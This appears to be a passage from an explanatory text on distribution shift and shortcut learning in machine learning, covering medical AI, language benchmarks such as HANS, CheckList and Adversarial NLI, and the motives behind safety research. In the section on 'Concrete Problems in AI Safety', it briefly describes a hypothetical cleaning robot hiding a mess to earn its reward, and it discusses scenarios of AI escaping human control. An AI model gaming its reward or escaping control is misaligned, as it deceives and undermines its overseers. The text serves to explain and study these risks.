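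The network's diagnoses remained accurate in use. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Image quality was still a problem, and Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images at 8% to 39%. Patients would have benefited from a network more robust to blur and dim light, but also from better lamps and a faster internet connection.

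### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Choosing the model with the best test score may not protect a buyer from unexpected failures. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

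They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at rate $\beta$ and recover at rate $\gamma$. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch it, the number of infected people is

$$I(t) \approx I_0\,e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$$

Early data, however plentiful, therefore determine only the difference between the two rates. Suppose one model has daily rates of $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, and another has 0.4 and 0.2. Both fit the first weeks equally well, since the difference is 0.2 in each case. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts only 15%.

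Neural networks have millions of parameters, which leaves far more room for such ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting point. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 2.4 points on the pixelated pictures in ImageNet-C. Networks for detecting diabetic retinopathy were also about equally accurate on images from familiar types of camera, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type left out of training.

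Shortcuts are one source of this ambiguity. As with the stars and moons described earlier, we cannot tell from a score on familiar data whether a network is using the appearance of the lungs or recognising the hospital. An additional test, such as swapping the markers, can help.

### WILDS and the specialised methods

Researchers had meanwhile proposed many training methods to make models work on new sources of data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS* to test such methods on real shifts, and the benchmark grew to ten datasets. One is Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task described earlier. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 93.2% at the hospitals that supplied the training images and 70.3% at a new one. Accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs, which is a clear case of underspecification.

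Another dataset comes from wildlife cameras. Accuracy fell only from 75.7% at familiar cameras to 71.6% at new ones, but macro F1, a score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 out of 100. Accuracy fell less because it depends mostly on common animals and empty frames. None of the specialised methods that Koh and colleagues first tried did consistently better than ordinary training.

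Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. In a typical test, a network learns from photographs, paintings and sketches, and then has to classify cartoons. Earlier papers had chosen the settings for their methods in different ways, and some did not explain how. This matters because a researcher who picks the settings that work best on the cartoons has used information that a real developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the methods on seven datasets under the same rules. No specialised method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

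The result and the success with X-ray direction are consistent, because Janizek and colleagues knew which cue was unreliable and removed it. Most general methods have to infer from a few training sources what will stay the same in the next one, and three hospitals may provide too little evidence for that.

### Checks after a model is in use

Given these results, local testing is the most dependable safeguard, but many hospitals do too little of it. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Models can also stay in use long after their weaknesses are known. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations still used the first version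 of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

Regulators have concentrated on the evidence developers submit before a product goes on sale. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration completed guidance that lets developers get advance approval for planned changes to a medical AI model, such as retraining it on new data. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure these products' performance in everyday use and detect a decline when patients, equipment or medical practice change.

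## Language tests that exposed shortcuts: HANS, contrast sets and CheckList

The X-ray networks picked up shortcuts from scanners and metal markers, but many of the shortcuts in language datasets came from the people who wrote the examples. The same kind of people wrote the training and test sets, so ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem. Two studies in 2017 and 2018 found early evidence of it.

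### Distracting sentences and one-sentence guesses

SQuAD is a reading test with 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. A program answers each question by picking out a stretch of text from the paragraph. In 2017 the best program had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. One paragraph states that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A strong program answered correctly at first, but it answered "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a sentence saying that a quarterback of that name had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

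A program drafted these sentences by replacing words in the question with opposites or similar names, then turning the result into a statement with an invented answer. Paid workers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that conflicted with the right answer. When the researchers used whichever of up to five sentences lowered the score most, the average F1 score of the sixteen programs tested fell from 75% to 36%. A sentence picked at random lowered it to about 47%, so most of the drop required no knowledge of the program being tested. Human scores fell by only about three points with the random sentences.

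A small-perturbation attack makes a network change its answer even though the picture still shows the same thing. The reading programs had the opposite weakness, which Jia and Liang call overstability. They treated sentences with different meanings as equivalent because the words were similar. Training one program on such sentences raised its score under attack from 35% to 70%. But it scored only 39% when the researchers moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the invented answers, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence.

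The other warning came from natural language inference, the task of judging how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). To build the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

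In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, although the task should be impossible without the premise. Always choosing the most common label would be correct on 34% and 35%, respectively.

The workers had left clues to the label in their wording. They often used "nobody" or "no" in contradictions and replaced specific words with general ones in entailments. Some clues may have come from the instructions, where the sample entailment for a picture of two running dogs mentioned "animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in SNLI. One of the best full models scored 93% on the SNLI pairs that the one-sentence classifier got right and 73% on the rest. Some of the remaining pairs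 may be harder, but the gap suggests that the model relied on the same clues.

Sentence pairs written by language models also contain clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis do well on such pairs. Classifiers trained on one model's pairs also worked better on other models' pairs than on SNLI, which suggests that the clues are similar across models.

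### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for particular shortcuts. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI assume entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. For each rule, the table shows a pair on which it gives the wrong answer.

| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis |
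|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Learning these rules helps a model fit its training data. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 contradict it, so the rule gives the right answer for 89% of these pairs.

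HANS has 30,000 pairs built from templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, which had learned from a large body of text, partly by filling in missing words, before its training on MultiNLI. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, where guessing would give 50%, it had these scores:

| Shortcut | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
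|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. The six scores average 55%, close to what guessing would give, but BERT got 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

The sentences are not easy for people either. Workers on Mechanical Turk scored 76%, and three linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

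McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data, because earlier work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tasks. When they added 30,000 pairs in the style of HANS to MultiNLI, BERT's scores on HANS rose to about 100%, with no loss on MultiNLI. Part of this gain came from learning the templates. When they left out the passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow but kept similar ones whose hypothesis does not, BERT got every passive of the missing kind wrong. On another group's sentences about comparisons, the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

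Special training methods have not fully solved the problem for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that, with ordinary training, BERT's accuracy is between 1% and 10% on the three kinds of non-entailed pair. The best method that preserved accuracy on the other pairs raised this to 55% for lexical overlap, 19% for subsequences and 35% for constituents.

### Contrast sets

HANS tests only for shortcuts that researchers have already thought of. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general test. Experts, preferably the people who built a dataset, take examples from its test set and make small edits that usually change the right answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

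In one dataset, a model has to decide whether an argument is for or against a claim. In one example, the claim is that students should wear school uniforms, and the argument against it is that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are meant to remove. If an expert edits the claim to say that uniforms should be banned, the same argument supports it. A model that has learned to link certain words about uniforms with "against" will get the edited version wrong.

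The consistency score is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets everything right. With $N$ sets $C_1, \ldots, C_N$, each including its original example,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x)=y \text{ for every } (x,y) \in C_i\big\}$$

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. Scores were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the original tests. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

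| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic (F1) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
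| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The edits made the examples only a little harder for people. On four of the datasets, the researchers' colleagues who had not written the edits scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals.

Low consistency should be interpreted carefully, because the score falls quickly even when mistakes are unrelated. A model that gets exactly two of the three examples right in every set has 67% accuracy and zero consistency. In the last row of the table, each set has one original and one edited sentence, so a model with unrelated mistakes would get both right about 0.647 × 0.460 = 30% of the time. The measured consistency is much lower, at 17.3%, so success on one version tended to go with failure on the other.

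This fits the researchers' explanation. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The model's answer seems to depend only on the words before the phrase, so it can get only one of the two right.

Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand examples took one person about a week. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a model's errors near a given example but cannot prove that the model is right there, because nobody can write every possible edit.

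### CheckList

Software engineers routinely test whether a program behaves correctly on chosen inputs, without looking at its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, adapted this practice to language. CheckList asks a tester to list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and to try up to three kinds of test for each:

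- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. A program that detects sentiment, for example, should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction or not at all. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

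Invariance and directional tests do not need labelled examples, because they compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input. Templates such as "I didn't love the {food, flight, service}" let a tester produce hundreds of cases at once.

In November 2019 the researchers tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. The table gives the failure rates.

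| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Minimum functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Invariance: add a random web address or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

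These results are evidence that ordinary tests miss specific weaknesses. A version of BERT trained on film reviews was right on 91.5% of the real review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end. The services' failure rates are not estimates of how often they fail customers, because the researchers published the tests with high failure rates, and real tweets may seldom contain sentences like those in the tests.

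Some of the failures followed social stereotypes. The researchers gave a BERT reading-comprehension model sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked it who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but when the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The pattern reversed for secretaries.

The method also helped people who already tested their systems carefully. Microsoft's sentiment team had its own test sets for negation and years of customer complaints, yet it found many unknown bugs in a five-hour session. In a separate study, 18 people each spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those using the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those without either.

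### Pretrained models and new sources of text

Researchers designed HANS, contrast sets and CheckList to find failures. By contrast, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, measured how models trained on one source of text perform on another. They compared older designs, such as LSTMs, which read words in order, with pretrained transformers, such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which learn from a large body of general text before training on a particular task.

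| Training data, then new data | LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: long public film reviews, then short reviews by critics | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Sentiment: short reviews by critics, then long public ones | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Similarity: image captions, then video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity: headlines, then other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

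The sentiment scores are accuracies in percent, and the similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The transformers lost much less in every row, but they still lost a lot in the last one.

Pretrained models were also better at signaling unfamiliar text through low confidence. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of unfamiliar text, BERT wrongly flagged an average of 33% of familiar sentences, compared with 92% for the LSTM. Larger versions of BERT were not more robust to new sources than smaller ones. The researchers think the variety of the pretraining text helps, since RoBERTa learned from more text than BERT and usually lost less performance on new sources.

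BERT fails badly on HANS after training on MultiNLI, even though its accuracy can hold steady across different sources of text. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI pairs from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone pairs, 82.3% on pairs from letters and 80.8% on pairs from face-to-face conversations. Its accuracy probably held steady because paid workers wrote the hypotheses for all three sources under much the same instructions, so a shortcut learned from one source also works on the others, just as a shortcut learned at one hospital can work at another.

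### Examples written to fool the current model

Language benchmarks were also quickly becoming too easy for models, which passed the estimated human score on GLUE, a popular collection of tasks, within about a year. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to build a test that could get harder as models improved. They gave workers a passage and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that the current model would get wrong. The workers saw the model's answer immediately and could try up to five times, or ten in later rounds. An example counted only if at least two other people agreed with its label. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

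The models became harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18% of attempts in the first round to about 8% in the next two. Even so, a RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds and several other datasets scored only 53.7% on the combined ANLI test, compared with 92.6% on SNLI.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a public website, *Dynabench*, which began with language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. They argued that the worst case matters more than the average case for systems people will rely on in critical settings.

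Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that tests built from a target model's mistakes reward other models for being different from it rather than better. ImageNet-A had the same problem because it contained only photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Such tests may also leave out skills that the target model had already mastered.

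ANLI's own results show how much the choice of target model matters. Workers wrote the first round against BERT and the other two against RoBERTa. These are the scores of both models after training on only SNLI and MultiNLI:

| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa outperforms BERT on the ordinary test and looks much better in Round 1, but it falls behind BERT in the rounds aimed at RoBERTa. For their next round, the Dynabench researchers targeted two models with different designs, which should reduce this distortion but cannot remove it.

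Bowman and Dahl raise the related concern that experts who write tests may concentrate on the phenomena they already study. They consider such tests useful for diagnosing particular faults but not for ranking models in general. For ranking, they recommend ordinary test sets with better examples, more reliable labels and enough difficult cases to separate strong models. This distinction is reasonable, and HANS and CheckList are most useful for finding faults that a developer can fix.

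### Language models in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI when given only a few examples. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports scores of 71.4% for GPT-4o, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. None of these models had special training for the task.

The study also examined whether today's models still benefit from shortcuts, by deleting all the nouns from the sentences. People then find many of the pairs difficult or impossible to judge. To compare models, the researchers calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

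$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{ordinary accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage on MultiNLI but only 26% on ANLI. The other models that answered directly showed the same pattern, whatever their size. Grok 4.7 was the exception, keeping 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, though the researchers tested it on only 400 examples per task.

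MultiNLI has been public for years, so the models might have recognised its examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between a model's exposure to the text and its success without nouns. They also collected 368 new pairs that no model could have seen. Some followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, while others avoided the known clues. All eight language models kept more of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style. When they deleted small words such as "not" and kept the nouns and verbs, the pattern reversed. The new set is small, but these results are strong evidence that the clues come from the way people write such examples and that models can use them without training on MultiNLI.

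Newer tests can contain similar shortcuts. *JustLogic* (2025) tests whether a model can tell if a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph of premises. The paragraph always contains the statement or its opposite when the answer is true or false, but not when the answer is uncertain. A simple rule based on this overlap answers 71.8% of the questions correctly, more than GPT-4o's 65.6%. On the questions that the rule gets wrong, GPT-4o's score falls to 55.1%, while GPT-5.5's falls only from 88.8% to 83.2%. Removing the shortcut widened GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B from 24 to 34 points, so the original test had understated the gap between them.

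## Safety research without the catastrophic-risk argument

The programs in the nine cases had ordinary abilities and could mostly harm the people who relied on them. Public debate about AI safety in the same years often concerned a different danger, that far more capable systems might one day escape human control and threaten humanity. A researcher could reject that idea entirely and still have good reasons to work on reliability.

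### Two sets of premises

The everyday case for reliability research needs five claims:

1. People use machine-learning models in decisions that matter.
2. The data that these models receive sometimes differ from their training data.
3. The models then make more mistakes, often without any sign that something is wrong.
4. Some of these silent errors do serious harm.
5. Research can make the errors rarer or easier to notice.

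The earlier cases support the first four. About 65% of US hospitals use predictive models, a wildlife classifier's error rate doubled at unfamiliar cameras, and the first version of Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. Support for the fifth is more mixed. AugMix greatly reduced errors on corrupted images, but seven years of research improved detection of near anomalies on ImageNet by only about six points.

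The argument from catastrophe adds three claims:

6. Future AI systems could cause a global disaster, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
7. Ordinary trial and error will probably not remove the responsible faults in time.
8. Research done now can lower the risk.

The claims in the first list don't depend on those in the second, so someone who thinks claim 6 is absurd can still accept the whole everyday case. Even if claims 6 to 8 are true, reliability research may not be the right response, because a very capable system might cause a disaster by competently pursuing a bad goal on familiar data.

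The second list can still change priorities. Let $E$ be the everyday harm that a project prevents, $\Delta$ the amount by which it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and $L$ the harm that a catastrophe would do. The project's value is then

$$V = E + \Delta \cdot L$$

Suppose $L$ is one million units of harm, and consider two hypothetical projects. A detector of unfamiliar hospital scans prevents 10 units of everyday harm and lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, so its value is 11. A study of how to supervise far more capable systems prevents 2 units of everyday harm and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 20 in a million, so its value is 22. Someone who sets $\Delta$ to zero would value the projects at 10 and 2. That person and someone who counts catastrophic risk would both think the scan detector is worth building, but they would fund the two projects in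 opposite order.

### Distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, put distribution shift on a list of five AI safety problems. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
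- It hides a mess to earn its reward (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask people about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets two goals for a model trained on data from a distribution $p_0$ and used on data from $p^*$. The model should usually do well on $p^*$, and it should recognise when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second goal covers both anomaly detection and calibration. The paper cites first-hand experience of speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and made confident mistakes on noisy ones. It also gives the hypothetical example of a program that overloads a power grid because it wrongly concludes that a region is short of electricity.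 Safety checks can fail in the same way if, for example, a learned vision system decides whether a robot's route is clear, because an unfamiliar scene may disable the check without anyone noticing.

The paper treats the standard statistical remedies with some caution. One of them estimates a model's error on new data by giving extra weight to the training examples that resemble those data:

$$\text{error on } p^* = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\right]$$

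Suppose fog appears in 1% of the training pictures but half of the later ones. Each foggy training picture then gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50. Only ten pictures in a labelled sample of 1,000 are foggy, and one extra mistake among them raises the estimated error by five percentage points. The method also assumes that the right label for a given input stays the same. Nobody can test that assumption without labels from the new source, and Amodei and colleagues considered this especially worrying for safety because a failure would give no warning.

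"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed catastrophe briefly. Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, but the paper argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Its conclusion called small accidents a very concrete threat and said that the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. It still recommended an approach that would remain relevant as systems became more powerful, and predicted that the problems it described would matter for both short-term and long-term risks.

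The paper therefore leaves claim 6 open. Its argument does not depend on threats to humanity's long-term future, but its acknowledgements thank Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, who have both written about such threats, so people who took them seriously had some part in the paper.

### The motives that papers stated

Hendrycks and Gimpel cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in the same year, in the first paragraph of their paper on softmax confidence. The table lists their stated motive alongside those of four other works from the cases.

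| Work | Stated motive | Relation to the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 | Silent errors could cause serious accidents and hold back AI in medicine; detecting them matters to AI safety | Uses claims 1 to 5 |
| ImageNet-C, 2019 | Safety-critical uses need classifiers that can cope with common corruptions | Uses claims 1 to 5, with less stress on silence |
| Recht and colleagues, 2019 | The aim of machine learning is to produce models that generalise to new data | Needs no claim about harm |
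| Zech and colleagues, 2018 | A network that fails at a new hospital could harm patients | Uses claims 1 to 4 |
| Gilmer and colleagues, 2018 | Defences should protect real systems from plausible attackers | Replaces natural change in claim 2 with an attacker |

None of these motives requires claim 6. The motive for rebuilding the ImageNet test set assumes the least, since a scientist may want to know whether published accuracy figures hold up even if no one ever uses the classifiers. Of the five motives summarised here, only the one for the paper on softmax confidence mentions AI safety as a field. But the paper's example is a diagnostic program that should have flagged a difficult case for a doctor. The paper also warns that such mistakes could block later medical uses of machine learning, which could concern a hospital manager or an investor too.

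A paper's argument can also differ from its authors' wider views. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote both the softmax paper and ImageNet-C, later directed the Center for AI Safety, which is known for warning about human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, his co-author on ImageNet-C, was publicly sceptical of the best-known scenario for how AI could cause such a disaster.

### Thomas Dietterich's position

Dietterich is a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, he did not rule out a chain reaction in which machines repeatedly improve their own intelligence, but saw no evidence that one was likely. One reason was that the learning systems of the time ran out of memory. CALO, a digital assistant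 he had worked on, filled its disks in about a week. He was already studying how to give machines a model of their own competence, so that they could avoid situations too complex for them.

Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, divided the supposed chain reaction into four steps. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover structure that makes hard computations easier, design new hardware and algorithms that exploit this structure, and give these creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He considered the first three steps potentially very beneficial and the fourth dangerous. He argued that an intelligence explosion would not happen by accident, but that nobody could rule one out if the fourth step were repeated enough times. He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can pass on to its creations, which he thought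 engineers could easily do.

Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, another former AAAI president, set priorities the same year in Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They thought that an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of algorithms. They urged their colleagues to concentrate on five nearer risks:

- programming errors, including bad behaviour in unforeseen situations
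- cyberattacks
- literal obedience to badly worded commands
- confused handovers between people and machines
- effects on jobs and wealth

They still wanted researchers to keep investigating any possible loss of control, even if the risk seemed very small and distant. They also noted that an autonomous system with access to financial markets or weapons could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

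Dietterich's presidential address, published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), made robustness its main subject. It starts with the examples of self-driving cars, robotic surgery, share trading, power grids and autonomous weapons. Dietterich distinguishes "known unknowns", which a system's model represents as uncertain, from "unknown unknowns", which the model leaves out. A complete model is impossible because no one can list everything that must be true for an action to work. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, for example, but it also needs to have no potato in its tailpipe. A complete model would also be undesirable, since more complex models need more training data. Every AI system, however intelligent, will therefore have to act on an incomplete model of the world.

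This sceptic took money from a programme that people worried about advanced AI had helped to create. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, records a recommended grant of $200,000 for his work on anomaly detection, from a Future of Life Institute programme funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. In 2018 his team presented a way to choose an alarm threshold that catches, say, 99% of unfamiliar objects. It needs labelled examples of familiar objects and an unlabelled sample from the place of use, such as pictures from cars on the road, with an estimate of the share $\alpha$ that is unfamiliar. Let $F(t)$ be the share of a group that scores at or below threshold $t$ and so raises no alarm. The sample is a mixture of the two groups, so

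$$F_{\text{unfamiliar}}(t) = \frac{F_{\text{sample}}(t) - (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{familiar}}(t)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, and at some threshold 70% of familiar objects and 63.1% of the sample raise no alarm. The formula gives (0.631 − 0.9 × 0.70)/0.1 = 1%, so the detector misses one unfamiliar object in a hundred. If the estimate of $\alpha$ is too high, the method overestimates this miss rate, which is the safer error. The method needs a large sample. With 10,000 pictures, the typical sampling error in the 63.1% is about half a percentage point, and dividing by 0.1 turns that into five points, far more than the 1% target. At this threshold, the detector also raises false alarms on 30% of familiar objects.

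Proofs that detection is often impossible assume that only familiar data is available, so they don't apply when the extra sample is used. Drivers benefit from the result whichever view of superintelligence is correct.

### One heading for everyday and extreme risks

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) brought the two kinds of concern together. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The 2021 paper defined machine-learning safety as research that makes adopting the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from many situations that are each rare but together hard to avoid.

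"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divided the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that represent and safely pursue human values) and systemic safety (using machine learning against wider threats such as cyberattacks). It included anomaly detection and calibration under monitoring. The table sorts some of the paper's examples by scale.

| Research topic | Everyday hazard | Larger hazard |
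|---|---|---|
| Robustness to rare events | A car meets a stop sign that is tilted, or that a traffic officer holds upside down | Automated trading wipes out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes, as in 2010 |
| Anomaly detection | Operators get no warning of a potential fault | Someone uses a model to help develop new weapons |
| Calibration | A person cannot tell when to override a model | People defer to models so much that they give up too much control |

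The arrangement allows two researchers to work on the same detector for different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues also offer arguments for starting early that apply at either scale. They cite an estimate that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. They also use Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, as an example of what competitive pressure can do.

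Research under the shared heading can still have different priorities. Someone concerned only with everyday harm might want better calibration for common hospital scans, while the 2021 paper calls for tests with extreme events that are difficult even for people. It also focuses on problems that greater capability may worsen or that are likely to become harder within the decade. This would exclude a fault that disappears as models improve, even if it does great harm in the meantime.

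*Unsolved Problems* did not replace the earlier list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the two surveys as complementary.

### What persuaded people

These documents show what researchers wrote, but they are much weaker evidence of what convinced them or their readers, because introductions have to satisfy reviewers and proposals have to appeal to funders. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safetywashing* that researchers may present general improvements as safety work to attract grants, and that work by well-known safety researchers is often labeled as safety work automatically.

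GiveWell recorded Dietterich's view that grants would probably draw more academics into safety research. After a 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, he thought a research community was forming around the subject and doing excellent work. This shows that the field was growing, but not how many of its researchers had changed their minds and how many had already been studying robustness under another name.

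Surveys of researchers' beliefs do not settle the question either. In one large poll, half of the respondents put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. Dietterich was one of about 20,000 researchers invited, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined because many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If many others declined for the same reason, the poll overstates the field's concern. Even an accurate measure of that concern would not explain why anyone chose to study distribution shift. That would require asking researchers, preferably at the time they made the choice.

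### Does reliability simply follow from capability?

Ren and colleagues argued that even if the everyday premises are true, a safety score that rises whenever models become more capable is a problem, because developers will improve it anyway and can advertise an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety. Two of them, Hendrycks and Steven Basart, had helped build ImageNet-A, so they were partly criticising their own earlier work.

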